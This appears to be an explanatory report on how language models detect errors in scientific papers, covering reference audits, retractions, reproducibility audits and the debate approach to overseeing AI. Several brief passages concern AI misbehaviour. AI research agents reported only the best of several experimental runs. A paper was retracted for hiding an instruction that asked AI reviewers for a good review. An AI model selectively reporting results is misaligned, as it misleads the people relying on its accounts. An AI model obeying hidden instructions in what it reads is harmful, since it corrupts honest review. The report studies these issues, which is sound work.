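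Authors who check their own drafts are best placed to deal with false reports, because they know the paper well and benefit directly from any real error they find. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors who had tried Google's tool before submitting to two computer-science conferences. At STOC, a theory conference, 55.8% of respondents said the tool's feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact, but 97% said they would use it again. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, the figures were 64.8% and 92%.

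The survey had 857 responses and the tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions, so the respondents may have been more enthusiastic than most. One of their most frequent complaints was that the tool falsely claimed a proof was wrong. Jayaram and colleagues say they have fixed the other two common problems, with dates and reading PDFs, but are still working on this one.

A journal's reviewers benefit less from the same flags than the paper's authors do. They know the paper less well, so each flag takes them longer to check, and they have less reason to regret an error that isn't their own. An editor can save the reviewers' time by sending the flags straight to the authors, but the authors then have to answer every false one to get the paper accepted. If a project posts unchecked flags publicly, it may also damage the authors' reputations.

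The checker's precision on cleaner papers is an estimated 57%, so if its flags determined a producer's reward, 43% of the penalties on those papers would be for correct statements.

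## Have the reports led to corrections and retractions?

Before a confirmed error is corrected, the authors usually have to admit the mistake, and for a published article the journal has to print a notice. None of the published corrections and retractions described below can be traced to a flag from a language model, though such cases may exist, since a notice need not mention who or what found the error. The clearest effects of these checkers so far are on drafts, which hundreds of authors say they changed before submitting.

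### Who found the errors

Joe Schwarcz noticed the missing zero without AI, and this led to the correction that inspired the Black Spatula Project. People tried the prompt on language models only afterwards.

There is little public record of what the scanning projects' reports led to. The Black Spatula Project wrote to authors privately. Some authors reportedly confirmed errors to YesNoError by email, but they may not have corrected them. Those emails concerned arXiv preprints, and authors can post a new version of a preprint without a journal notice.

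In recent cases covered by Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions, the finder was a person wherever the coverage names one.

| Paper | Who raised the problem | What the publisher did, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Survey on AI use and confidence at work, *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* | Sandra Grinschgl of the University of Bern, later with two colleagues | Retracted it because the author refused to share data with the editors |
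| Paper in a biomechanics journal | Nick Brown, co-inventor of GRIM | Retracted it over a hidden instruction asking AI reviewers for a good review |
| Editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | Not named | Retracted it because the authors could not explain fake references |
| Study of chatbots and conspiracy theories, *Science* | The authors themselves | Issued an expression of concern over inconsistent data, though the authors say the findings stand |

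Grinschgl became suspicious of the survey when she saw that the bars in a chart did not match their labels. A language model might have caught the mismatch too, but there is no sign that one did.

### What rule-based checks achieved

Fixed-rule programs have a longer record. In August 2016 Chris Hartgerink, who had worked on the original statcheck study, posted statcheck reports on about 50,000 psychology papers to PubPeer. Many of the reports listed no inconsistencies. The German Psychological Society complained that false reports could harm authors' reputations, and much of the later argument concerned whether anyone should post unchecked results publicly.

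Nobody seems to have counted the corrections that resulted. Most inconsistencies that statcheck finds do not change whether a result is significant, so many authors probably had little reason to ask a journal for a formal notice.

Brian Wansink's case went much further. He studied eating habits at Cornell University and ran the laboratory behind the carrot and comfort-food papers. In late 2016 he wrote a blog post praising a visiting student who had kept analysing the data from a failed study until they yielded publishable results. Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown then examined four papers based on those data, which came from customers at a pizza buffet. Using GRIM and similar checks, they reported about 150 inconsistencies in early 2017.

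Journals retracted more than a dozen of Wansink's papers. *JAMA* and its sister journals retracted six of them in September 2018. Their editors had asked Cornell to verify the results, which it could not do without the original data. Cornell also found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and he resigned.

The checks gave the critics evidence that anyone could recompute, which made the case hard to dismiss. But Wansink's own blog post, not a program, drew attention to the papers, and most of the retractions came only after a university inquiry and more than a year of pressure from critics and journalists. Nobody pursued each of the 50,000 automated reports in this way.

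### Fabricated references

Fake references are among the easiest errors to confirm, because a reader only has to look for the cited work. If ease of checking were enough to get papers corrected, these errors should be among the first corrected.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues looked for invented references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They used AI to separate invented references from real ones with untidy details, such as a shortened title. Retraction Watch reports that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

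Rock-Torcivia reports that the audit flagged 2,564 papers as having one or two fabricated references and 246 as having three or more. These 2,810 papers included 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which doctors may rely on when writing treatment guidelines. The audit's estimated precision was 91%, so about one flag in eleven would be wrong.

Publishers had retracted or corrected only about 45 (1.6%) of the flagged papers. None of the retractions or corrections concerned fake references.

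This figure describes what publishers had already done when Topaz's group checked, not how they responded to the audit. It's quite possible that nobody had told them about most of these references, and the newest papers had been out for only a few months. The 1.6% therefore shows that journals were not finding the references on their own, but it doesn't show what they would do if given a list of them.

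A separate audit found a similar pattern. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched large scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. They then compared 2,241 biology preprints on bioRxiv that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published. They estimate that 85.3% of the non-existent references survived revision, peer review and editing. Some unmatched references may be real works missing from the databases, which a journal would be right to keep, so the survival rate for fake references could be somewhat lower.

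Publishers sometimes act on fake references in individual papers. In the education editorial, at least nine of the 31 references named articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. The editorial appeared in May 2026, and Taylor & Francis retracted it on 12 November, after asking the authors to account for the references. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* also retracted a paper by a high-school student who had used AI to find sources and had not verified them. Each retraction followed an investigation of a single paper, and dealing with 2,810 this way would require a great many investigations.

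### Confirmed flags without corrections

Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. Some of the flags were counterexamples to published theorems, so those errors were substantive.

Five out of five is encouraging but is weak evidence of precision in general. A checker whose flags were right 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in twenty tries (0.55⁵ = 0.05). He also chose papers in his own areas of interest, and he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed.

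One of the five was the faulty proof of Theorem 17 in Castillo-Ramirez's own paper. His co-author, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier, so the AI confirmed an error the authors already knew about. According to the AI, the theorem still seems to hold once the kernels are described correctly, and Castillo-Ramirez calls this a lucky case.

He does not mention a published correction to any of the five papers. He writes that journals rarely print corrections in mathematics and that many errors remain known only to specialists. For example, two authors knew about the Theorem 17 error and had no reason to hide it, and its discovery by an AI did not by itself lead to a correction in the journal.

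Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, found errors while using an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules. The predictions kept disagreeing with a reference database that dates back more than 75 years. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature by hand, he found that the errors were in the database. The work also turned up a typo in an older paper and poor measurements that modern reference works had copied from century-old studies.

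Pios's model made a prediction rather than checking papers for mistakes. The prediction differed greatly from the value in the database, which gave Pios a reason to investigate, but he had to find and read the original papers to learn which value was wrong. The account mentions no correction to the database or to the older papers.

The same article reports a much larger set of unresolved discrepancies. Researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents try to reproduce the main claims of 168 papers selected for talks at ICML in 2026. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. A reproduction may fail because the result is wrong, or because the agent made a mistake or lacked some of the materials. Someone would have to find out which before asking an author for a correction.

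### OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts

The withdrawals closest to a case of AI correcting AI happened outside the journals. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, produced largely by a model it had not released. It withdrew three of them a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Each now carries a notice explaining the gap. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions.

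Sources disagree about who found the sign error. OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, says that OpenAI withdrew the manuscripts after experts detected a significant error.

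Both accounts could be true if the experts were working for OpenAI, or if an outsider reported the error while the audit was under way. OpenAI knows best how it learned of the error, but it also has an interest in saying it found the mistake itself. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Dan Roberts, a research leader at the company, confirmed the withdrawals in a post on X and promised further corrections. None of these accounts credits a language model with the discovery. OpenAI may well have used one in its audit, but that is a guess, so the case can't be counted as a withdrawal prompted by AI.

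A different kind of automatic check could have prevented it. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign, so the error was presumably in a proof that nobody had translated into Lean. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the remaining proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

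One flag against the collection came from a language model. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about the manuscripts. The reply described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination" that needed a complete expert audit. The quoted reply identifies no faulty step, so someone would have to carry out the audit to confirm or dismiss the claim. An expert can confirm a sign error in much less time once it has been found.

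The withdrawals were unusually fast because OpenAI controlled both the manuscripts and the repository. It could act within a day, without having to persuade an author or wait for an editor.

### Corrections before publication

Authors who check a draft are in a similar position, because they can fix it without anyone's permission and avoid the embarrassment of a public notice.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool provides the best evidence on whether the reports have led to corrections and retractions. Google sent each report only to the paper's authors. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed those authors and asked, among other things, about serious errors and new experiments.

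| | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who responded | 124 | 733 |
| Tool found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the report | Not given | 31% |

The ICML question covered only errors in theoretical results and excluded quick fixes. News reports left out these limits and said that 35% of the authors credited the tool with finding errors.

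An hour's work is a rough measure of severity. Jason Li of Carnegie Mellon University, a STOC author, said the tool had spotted an error that was "easily fixable" but took him two hours to write down. Other errors were much worse. Vijay Vazirani of the University of California, Irvine, described a "subtle though fatal bug" in his algorithm, which he fixed in time. Another author had to change or add seven or eight pages because of a simple bug that the team had missed for months.

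The ICML figure can't be applied to all the papers in the trial, because authors the tool had helped may have been more likely to answer the survey. The percentages correspond to about 270 respondents with a significant error. If each of them wrote about a different paper and no other paper had such an error, just under 6% of all the submissions reviewed would have had one. The true share is probably between that and the survey figures.

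Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the ICML figure is higher because ICML is not a theory conference and its authors may be less rigorous about proofs. At STOC, reviewers rarely check proofs in full, so many of the errors found there would probably have been published.

The authors judged whether the errors were real, and no outsider checked their answers. But they had little reason to invent mistakes in their own work, and many spent hours fixing the errors. This is better evidence of an effect than any available for published papers. It suggests the tool led to more corrections in two rounds of submissions than anyone has traced to a language model in the published literature.

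Some economics journals have also arranged for Refine.ink, one of the paid services in Litvak's test, to check papers before publication. Castillo-Ramirez would like mathematics journals to offer an AI check at submission and have referees examine any concrete objection it produces.

Corrections to drafts leave almost no public record, because readers see only the corrected version. Outsiders therefore can't easily study which of a checker's flags were right, or use the errors to test another checker.

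### Why retraction is a poor label for error

Retractions are public and easy to count. Retraction Watch's database held more than 37,000 of them by December 2022. But a retraction is an editor's decision about a whole paper, and errors are only one of the reasons for it. Treating retracted papers as examples of bad research and all others as sound is therefore an unreliable way to test or train a checker.

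Many retractions concern misconduct or a corrupt review process. One publisher retracted 400 papers at once for violating its peer-review policies (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2022). Some of those papers may have contained no unusual errors, and a checker that read them carefully and found nothing would be marked wrong. The biomechanics paper with the hidden instruction is a poor test case for the same reason, because the instruction was dishonest but did not make any of the paper's results false.

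The stated reason for a retraction may also differ from the error that prompted the complaint. Grinschgl and her colleagues had reported inconsistent graphs and results in the survey on AI at work, but the journal retracted it because the author would not share his data. The *JAMA* retractions also happened because nobody could check the results against the original data. A checker that has only the paper cannot predict whether its author will respond to the journal.

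Retraction is also slow. The six *JAMA* retractions came about 20 months after the report on Wansink's pizza papers. A 2025 paper claiming that ChatGPT improves students' learning had hundreds of citations when its publisher retracted it over unreliable findings, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Until the retraction, anyone using the label would have counted the paper as sound.

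The larger problem is errors that never lead to a retraction. *Chemosphere* corrected the kitchenware paper twice instead of retracting it, and the mathematics papers with false theorems may never get a notice of any kind. This can badly distort a score. If the reference audit were scored against publishers' decisions, only about 45 of its 2,810 flagged papers would count as correct, a precision of 1.6%, compared with the audit's own estimate of 91%. If only notices about the references counted, precision would be zero.

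Withdrawals by authors are a somewhat better label, because authors know their work and don't need an editor to agree that it is wrong. This is partly why Zhang and Abernethy could use withdrawn arXiv papers to test checkers. But withdrawals don't match errors one to one either. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, and repaired proofs in others without withdrawing them. A test that treated the three as faulty and the other 719 as sound would count one error three times and miss the errors in the repaired proofs.

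A correction that identifies the faulty passage is much more useful. The first notice on the kitchenware paper gives the wrong number and the right one, so it could serve directly as a test case. Castillo-Ramirez proposes linking each paper to a public record that lists reported mistakes and shows whether anyone has confirmed them and whether the authors have fixed them. PubPeer already collects such reports, but it doesn't reliably separate confirmed errors from suspicions, so Son and colleagues had to check cases by hand when they built their benchmark.

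## Is an error easier to verify than the quality of a paper?

Journals publish few corrections precise enough to serve as labels. Anyone who wants more labels could ask experts to confirm flags, or ask reviewers how good each paper is. The argument for collecting errors has four steps:

1. A claimed error comes with a witness, such as a line of arithmetic or a pair of passages that contradict each other.
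2. Checking the witness costs less than finding the error.
3. Competent judges agree on whether the error is real more often than they agree on whether the paper is good.
4. So labels of error are more reliable than labels of quality.

The conclusion depends mostly on the claim about agreement between judges. Witnesses help explain why judges might agree, since everyone looks at the same passage instead of forming an overall impression. Collecting the labels is practical if checking each error takes little work. These points clearly hold for the missing zero in the kitchenware paper, but much less so for a badly designed experiment.

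### What a confirmed error settles

A paper is free of errors only if every statement in it is right, so one wrong statement is enough to show that it isn't. In one of the papers that Bianchi and colleagues scanned, the authors claim that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. A matrix M has this property only if x·Mx is never negative, whatever the vector x. Let A have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and let B have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Both qualify, because x·Ax = x₁² and x·Bx = (x₁ + x₂)², and squares are never negative. But for x = (1, −2):

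x·ABx = x₁² + x₁x₂ = 1 − 2 = −1

The claim is false as printed, and nothing else in the paper can change that. But refuting it doesn't refute the paper's other claims. Castillo-Ramirez's Theorem 17 still seems to hold despite its faulty proof, and the kitchenware study still found flame retardants.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on recall. Suppose that half the papers in a field contain one serious error each, and that the checker never raises a false flag. If its recall is 21%, roughly the best that Son and colleagues measured in 2025, a paper that it passes still has a 44% chance of containing an error:

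(0.5 × 0.79) / (0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5) = 0.44

Google's tool achieved a recall of about 90% on errors in proofs, and at 90% recall the chance falls to 9%. So a clean result can be informative, but only for kinds of error on which someone has measured recall.

Formal mathematics is an exception. Unlike the findings of an experimental paper, a theorem can be shown to be correct with a proof in Lean, so nobody has to rely on a failed search for mistakes. A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

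### The debate analogy

Computer scientists have a precise account of the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used it in *AI safety via debate* to work out how a person might supervise AI systems more capable than any human judge. They proposed that two systems argue over a question while a person decides who wins. To see what such a judge could decide in principle, they replaced the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

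In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

| What the judge receives | Formula | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One witness | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A witness and a rebuttal | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| As many rounds as a polynomial allows | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

If the judge can check a flag and its witness without help, the question of whether a paper contains an error is in NP. It resembles a large sudoku, which is hard to solve but easy to check once someone has filled it in. The opposite question, whether a paper is free of errors, is in coNP because every possible flag must fail. Most computer scientists believe that coNP problems do not in general have short witnesses.

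Judges can't assess many flags until someone has tried to rebut them. A judge who saw only the two acid concentrations in the chemistry paper that o3 misread would probably accept its flag unless someone pointed out that one of them was the concentration before mixing. A flag like this is right only if no rebuttal defeats it, which moves the question up to Σ₂P. A rebuttal may also be flawed and need its own rebuttal, and so on. A debate with enough rounds reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

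Debate can do this because it follows a single line of dispute. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes in a very large range. One debater states the total for the range and for each half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. They keep halving until one number is left, and the judge tests whether that number is prime instead of counting all the primes. A range of a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

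Later theoretical results suggest that a judge can check even a long witness with little work, provided that a capable opponent contests it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), if a full check takes T steps, the debaters do work proportional to T, while the judge's work grows only with the logarithm of T. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to inspect at most about 23 bits of a debate (log₂ 1,000,000 + 3) for anything that a circuit of a million logic gates can compute.

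The analogy assumes that H never makes a mistake, but human judges and language models do. It also assumes that the debaters play optimally, so one of them will find any fatal objection that exists. The evidence must also be available and genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. A judge has much the same problem with a paper whose data are unavailable.

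"Polynomial" also describes only how the work grows with the size of the problem, so a polynomial-time check could take a minute or a month. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". Their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical question. They tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with two programs taking turns revealing pixels to a third, the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This result is encouraging for debate, but the task is very different from judging a dispute over a clinical trial.

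### From arithmetic to omissions

Errors in papers range from those that fit the NP picture almost perfectly to those that hardly fit it at all. The examples below of confounding and a poor measure are invented.

| Kind of error | Example | What confirmation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7,000 × 60 given as 42,000 | A calculator |
| Reference that does not exist | A citation of a *Nature* article that nobody published | A search, and a check for a real work with garbled details |
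| Recomputed statistic | t(28) = 2.20 with p = .063 | A recalculation, and a check for corrections or one-sided tests |
| Contradiction in the text | 500 training steps in the text, 1,000 in a table | Both passages, and enough context to tell that they describe the same thing |
| Code that fails to reproduce a result | A script gives 0.64 where the table gives 0.80 | The code, data and hardware, and the authors' account of what the code should do |
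| Gap in a proof | A proof that misdescribes the kernels of certain maps | A specialist, or a counterexample |
| Confounding | Coffee drinkers get more lung cancer, but they also smoke more | Knowledge of the subject and often new data |
| Poor choice of measure | A test one week after a course, used to measure lasting knowledge | Agreement on what the study is for |
| Omission | Several runs of an experiment, of which the paper reports only the best | Records from outside the paper |

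The order is a judgement, because nobody seems to have measured how much work it takes to confirm all nine kinds of error. Individual errors can also be easier or harder to confirm than others of their kind. The false claim about matrices is among the easiest once somebody supplies the two matrices, while the misread formula in the kitchenware paper took a second study to confirm.

Even a reference that seems not to exist may be a real publication cited with the wrong details. Nature describes an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews containing 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were invented, and 45% of the rest were real publications with errors in their details, often a wrong or invalid identifier. There were therefore almost twice as many incorrect references to real publications as invented ones. A careless search would classify both kinds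 as missing, which is one reason even the audit of biomedical references had an estimated precision of 91% rather than 100%.

A gap in a proof is harder to confirm than a false theorem. If a checker reports that a step does not follow, the author can reply that the missing argument was too obvious to print, and someone then has to supply and check it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 of a proof, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters would have to narrow the dispute to one inference simple enough for the judge to follow. Without that help, the judge may have to guess, and mathematics flags were the least reliable kind in Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark.

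Confounding is difficult to verify for a different reason. The objection about smoking is easy to understand and quite plausible, but confirming it requires knowing who smoked in that particular study. If the authors never asked, smoking remains a possible explanation. A reviewer can reasonably complain that the data are missing and that smoking was not ruled out, but this is a weaker claim than saying the result is wrong.

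More data may not settle whether a study chose the wrong measure. A test one week after a course is a poor measure of lasting knowledge but a good measure of preparation for an exam the following week. Two experts who want different things from the study can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether choosing that test was an error.

Omissions often leave no trace in the paper. Nihar Shah and his colleagues examined two AI systems that carry out research projects and found that the systems had run an experiment several times and reported only the best result. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, this took "a lot of sleuthing to track down", and Shah's team wants such tools to log what they tried and what failed. The selected result looks like any other, but a reader with the log could confirm the omission by counting the runs.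 Similarly, none of the systems Litvak tried detected his deleted statement about a registered plan.

### When code fails to reproduce a result

Code seems ideal for checking a paper, because anyone can run it and compare the output with what the paper reports. SAI Labs, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, did this in its July 2026 audit of the 168 ICML talks, the top 0.7% of nearly 24,000 submissions. Its agents downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the experiments where they could, and compared the results with the paper's main claims.

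虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese report on the audit, reports 105 completed reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the paper's claims in 34 of these, and more than 80% in 8. Qazinform also reports 34 papers above 40%, but out of 92, which makes the share 37% rather than 32%. The median paper had 28–30% of its claims reproduced.

The other 70% of claims may still be true. The reported causes of failure include missing files, incomplete instructions, software that no longer works and public models that their owners have taken offline. These faults in the released materials leave a claim untested. Only a result that differs from the paper's counts directly against the claim. Human teams meet similar obstacles. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to replicate 30 highly cited AI studies but dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware. Of the other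 22, they fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five.

In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) measured how often a failed run points to something a paper's authors should fix. Before an AI agent ran anything, authors filled in a checklist for each table and figure in 36 papers. They stated what the code should reproduce, how closely, and under what limits, such as private data or a release that was only a small demonstration. The agent then checked 133 results.

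| | Authors should clarify or repair | No request needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction failed | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Reproduction succeeded | 3 | 45 | 48 |

If every failed run had counted as a flag, the precision of the flags would have been 17 out of 85, or 20%. The three requests after successful runs show the converse problem, that a script can run perfectly and still do something other than what the paper describes. The Stanford slides *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* abbreviate this to "run ≠ claim".

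A real mismatch between a paper and its code also doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Dong and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented table that gives root mean squared errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, while the script prints 0.64 and 0.36. The script's values are the squares of the table's, so most likely the script left out the final square root and the table is correct. The auditor can make a similar mistake. In a separate project on ICML papers, the organisers claimed that one paper had a wrong result, then withdrew the claim because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

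*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a project that Hugging Face ran over 19 days in the summer of 2026. In it, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers, and an automated judge assessed the results. The judge found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of the papers. But independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, or 11% of the total, and the share must be higher among papers that more than one team tried. Many tests were small, and each person got only $20 of free computing credit, so some of the conflict probably reflects thin evidence rather than a dispute between experts. It would still be unsafe to label a paper based on one such attempt.

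Running the code is still worthwhile. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks a paper's claims against several kinds of evidence. Removing the evidence from running code changed the system's verdict on 17% of the claims, more than removing any other single source did.

### Missing witnesses and expensive ones

People often report an error without specifying it, even when the error is their own. Zhang and Abernethy started with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of critical errors. A language model classified only 2,190 of the withdrawal notices (36%) as clearly specifying the error. The rest were vague, such as "This paper has been withdrawn due to some mistakes". Zhang and Abernethy then removed cases where the fault probably could not be seen in the manuscript, such as a bug in the code, unreliable raw data or an error in earlier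 work that the paper relied on.

A project can require a witness and reject any flag that lacks one. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues took roughly this approach in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* with AuditOwl, a system that compares papers with their code. Its findings cite specific places in both, and about half come with a test that a reader can run. Eleven machine-learning researchers assessed 120 findings and rejected only two as incorrect. This is good evidence that requiring a witness can produce flags that people accept. However, the requirement reduces coverage, because it excludes any omission that leaves no trace in the paper or the code.

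The claim that errors are easier to check than to find was strongest when people did the searching. Peer reviewers, editors and thousands of readers had missed the zero in the kitchenware paper, and confirming it took seconds. Language models make the search cheap. The Correctness Checker scans a paper for under $0.50, while 虎嗅网 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the ICML papers at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. If only a full reproduction could confirm an error, checking it would cost nearly 18,000 times as much as the scan, based on that median.

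Recognising an error can take specialist knowledge, which can be as scarce as computing time. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) describes a *Nature Communications* paper that used AI to predict what enzymes do. The paper drew 22,000 views and contained hundreds of wrong predictions, which people found only by painstakingly checking the results. Each wrong prediction is a specific error with a definite answer, but a judge has to know the enzyme to recognise it.

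For labelling, the more useful comparison is between checking a flag and judging a whole paper. A flag about a sum or a contradiction is clearly easier to check than a whole paper is to judge. But to check a flag about an ignored confounder, the judge may have to read the whole paper anyway, along with some of the literature behind it.

### Do judges agree more about errors than about quality?

Reviewers disagree about quality. NeurIPS ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees judged the same submissions. In 2021 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Their decisions also depended on novelty and a limited number of places, so the disagreement doesn't show that the committees saw different flaws.

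Averaging reviewers' scores hides their disagreement but doesn't remove it. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) calls reviewing "a non-verifiable problem with a partially verifiable outcome". That outcome is the numerical rating, which is verifiable only in the sense that one can look up what the reviewers gave. In the paper's data, a large share of the average ratings fell between 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, so a single harsh reviewer could change the order of many papers.

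In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a narrower idea of quality, whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 ICLR submissions and labelled those with an average reviewer soundness score of 3 or more as high and 2 or less as low. They excluded papers with scores in between and papers whose reviewers disagreed much or lacked confidence. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. This left 641 high-soundness and 458 low-soundness proposals.

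Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether each proposal was sound. With a standard prompt, they rated 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals as sound. A strict prompt told them to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. This lowered the rate to 19.9%, but the models also rejected most of the good proposals.

| Prompt | High-soundness proposals accepted | Low-soundness proposals rejected | Average of the two |
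|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 26.0% | 58.9% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 80.1% | 58.2% |

A coin toss would average 50%. The strict prompt made the models harsher, but overall it did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4, which did best with the standard prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one.

Some of these apparent mistakes may come from the labels. The reviewers had read whole papers, so they may have marked down a good plan because the authors carried it out badly, but the models saw only the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so these labels can't show how much experts agree. Newer models may also do better.

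Models achieve high recall on planted errors, but a model can find a wrong formula without being able to assess whether the experiment was worth running. Ho and colleagues also scored only the verdict, so rejecting a proposal could count as correct even if the model's reason was bad. If a checker must name the flaw, a judge can test whether the flaw is real. Yue and colleagues similarly argue that language models should audit a paper's empirical claims and that people should decide whether to accept it.

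A direct test of the argument would have several experts independently judge both the error flags on a set of papers and the papers' quality, then compare how often they agreed on each. No such study seems to exist. The closest is an experiment in which AI agents wrote two papers on research questions from unpublished human work. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. AI reviewing tools had already raised many of the same problems, but their usual verdict on one of the papers was only a "weak reject", and the most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts.

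The tools and the human reviewers agreed more about the papers' flaws than about how bad the papers were. This evidence is limited, because there were only two papers and a weak reject is still a rejection. The team's account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, adds that the human reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

Agreement about errors also varies with the evidence. The model judges in Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark agreed much more closely when they had an answer key. Curated collections can make both error labels and quality labels look more dependable than they are, because they leave out contested cases. Son and colleagues kept only errors that the papers' authors had admitted, and Ho and colleagues discarded papers whose reviewers disagreed.

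This evidence supports the conclusion for arithmetic, references, recomputed statistics and plain contradictions, as long as someone checks the obvious innocent explanations. The conclusion is doubtful for failed reproductions and for gaps in proofs without a counterexample. For confounding and the choice of measure, calling something an error is often a judgement of quality. Even for the errors that are easiest to verify, only the label "error" is reliable, because the reliability of "no error" depends on how well someone searched.

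### Severity

Even reliable labels may be of little use if they record only that a paper contains an error, because most papers do. To distinguish a misnumbered figure from a false theorem, someone has to judge how much each error matters, which depends on what they think the paper is for.

In the small set of AuditOwl judgements, researchers marked 12 findings as incorrect or trivial. Only two were incorrect and ten were trivial, so most of the complaints were about importance rather than accuracy. The severity ratings in Bianchi and colleagues' study also agreed only partly (a kappa of 0.66), even though all the errors had been confirmed.

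One can partly calculate an error's severity by correcting it, carrying the new value through the paper and seeing which results change. The program statcheck does a simple version of this when it reports whether a recomputed p-value falls on the other side of .05 from the published one. A mathematician can check whether a theorem can still be proved without the faulty lemma, and with working code one can fix a bug and rerun the experiment. Each of these checks produces evidence that others can check in turn, although rerunning an experiment may take a lot of computing.

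Nobody disputes the effect of correcting the missing zero in the kitchenware paper. The authors and their critics disagree over whether the paper was mainly about contamination or about danger to cooks, which can't be settled by recalculating.

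## How can error detection be turned into a reward for training?

A developer could use confirmed errors to reward a model for finding them or penalise a model for making them. The Chinese company DeepSeek has done both with mathematical proofs, and its model reached gold-medal scores in two school competitions. There is much less evidence for empirical papers, because the closest training runs reward reviews for qualities other than finding confirmed errors.

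### Sources of labels

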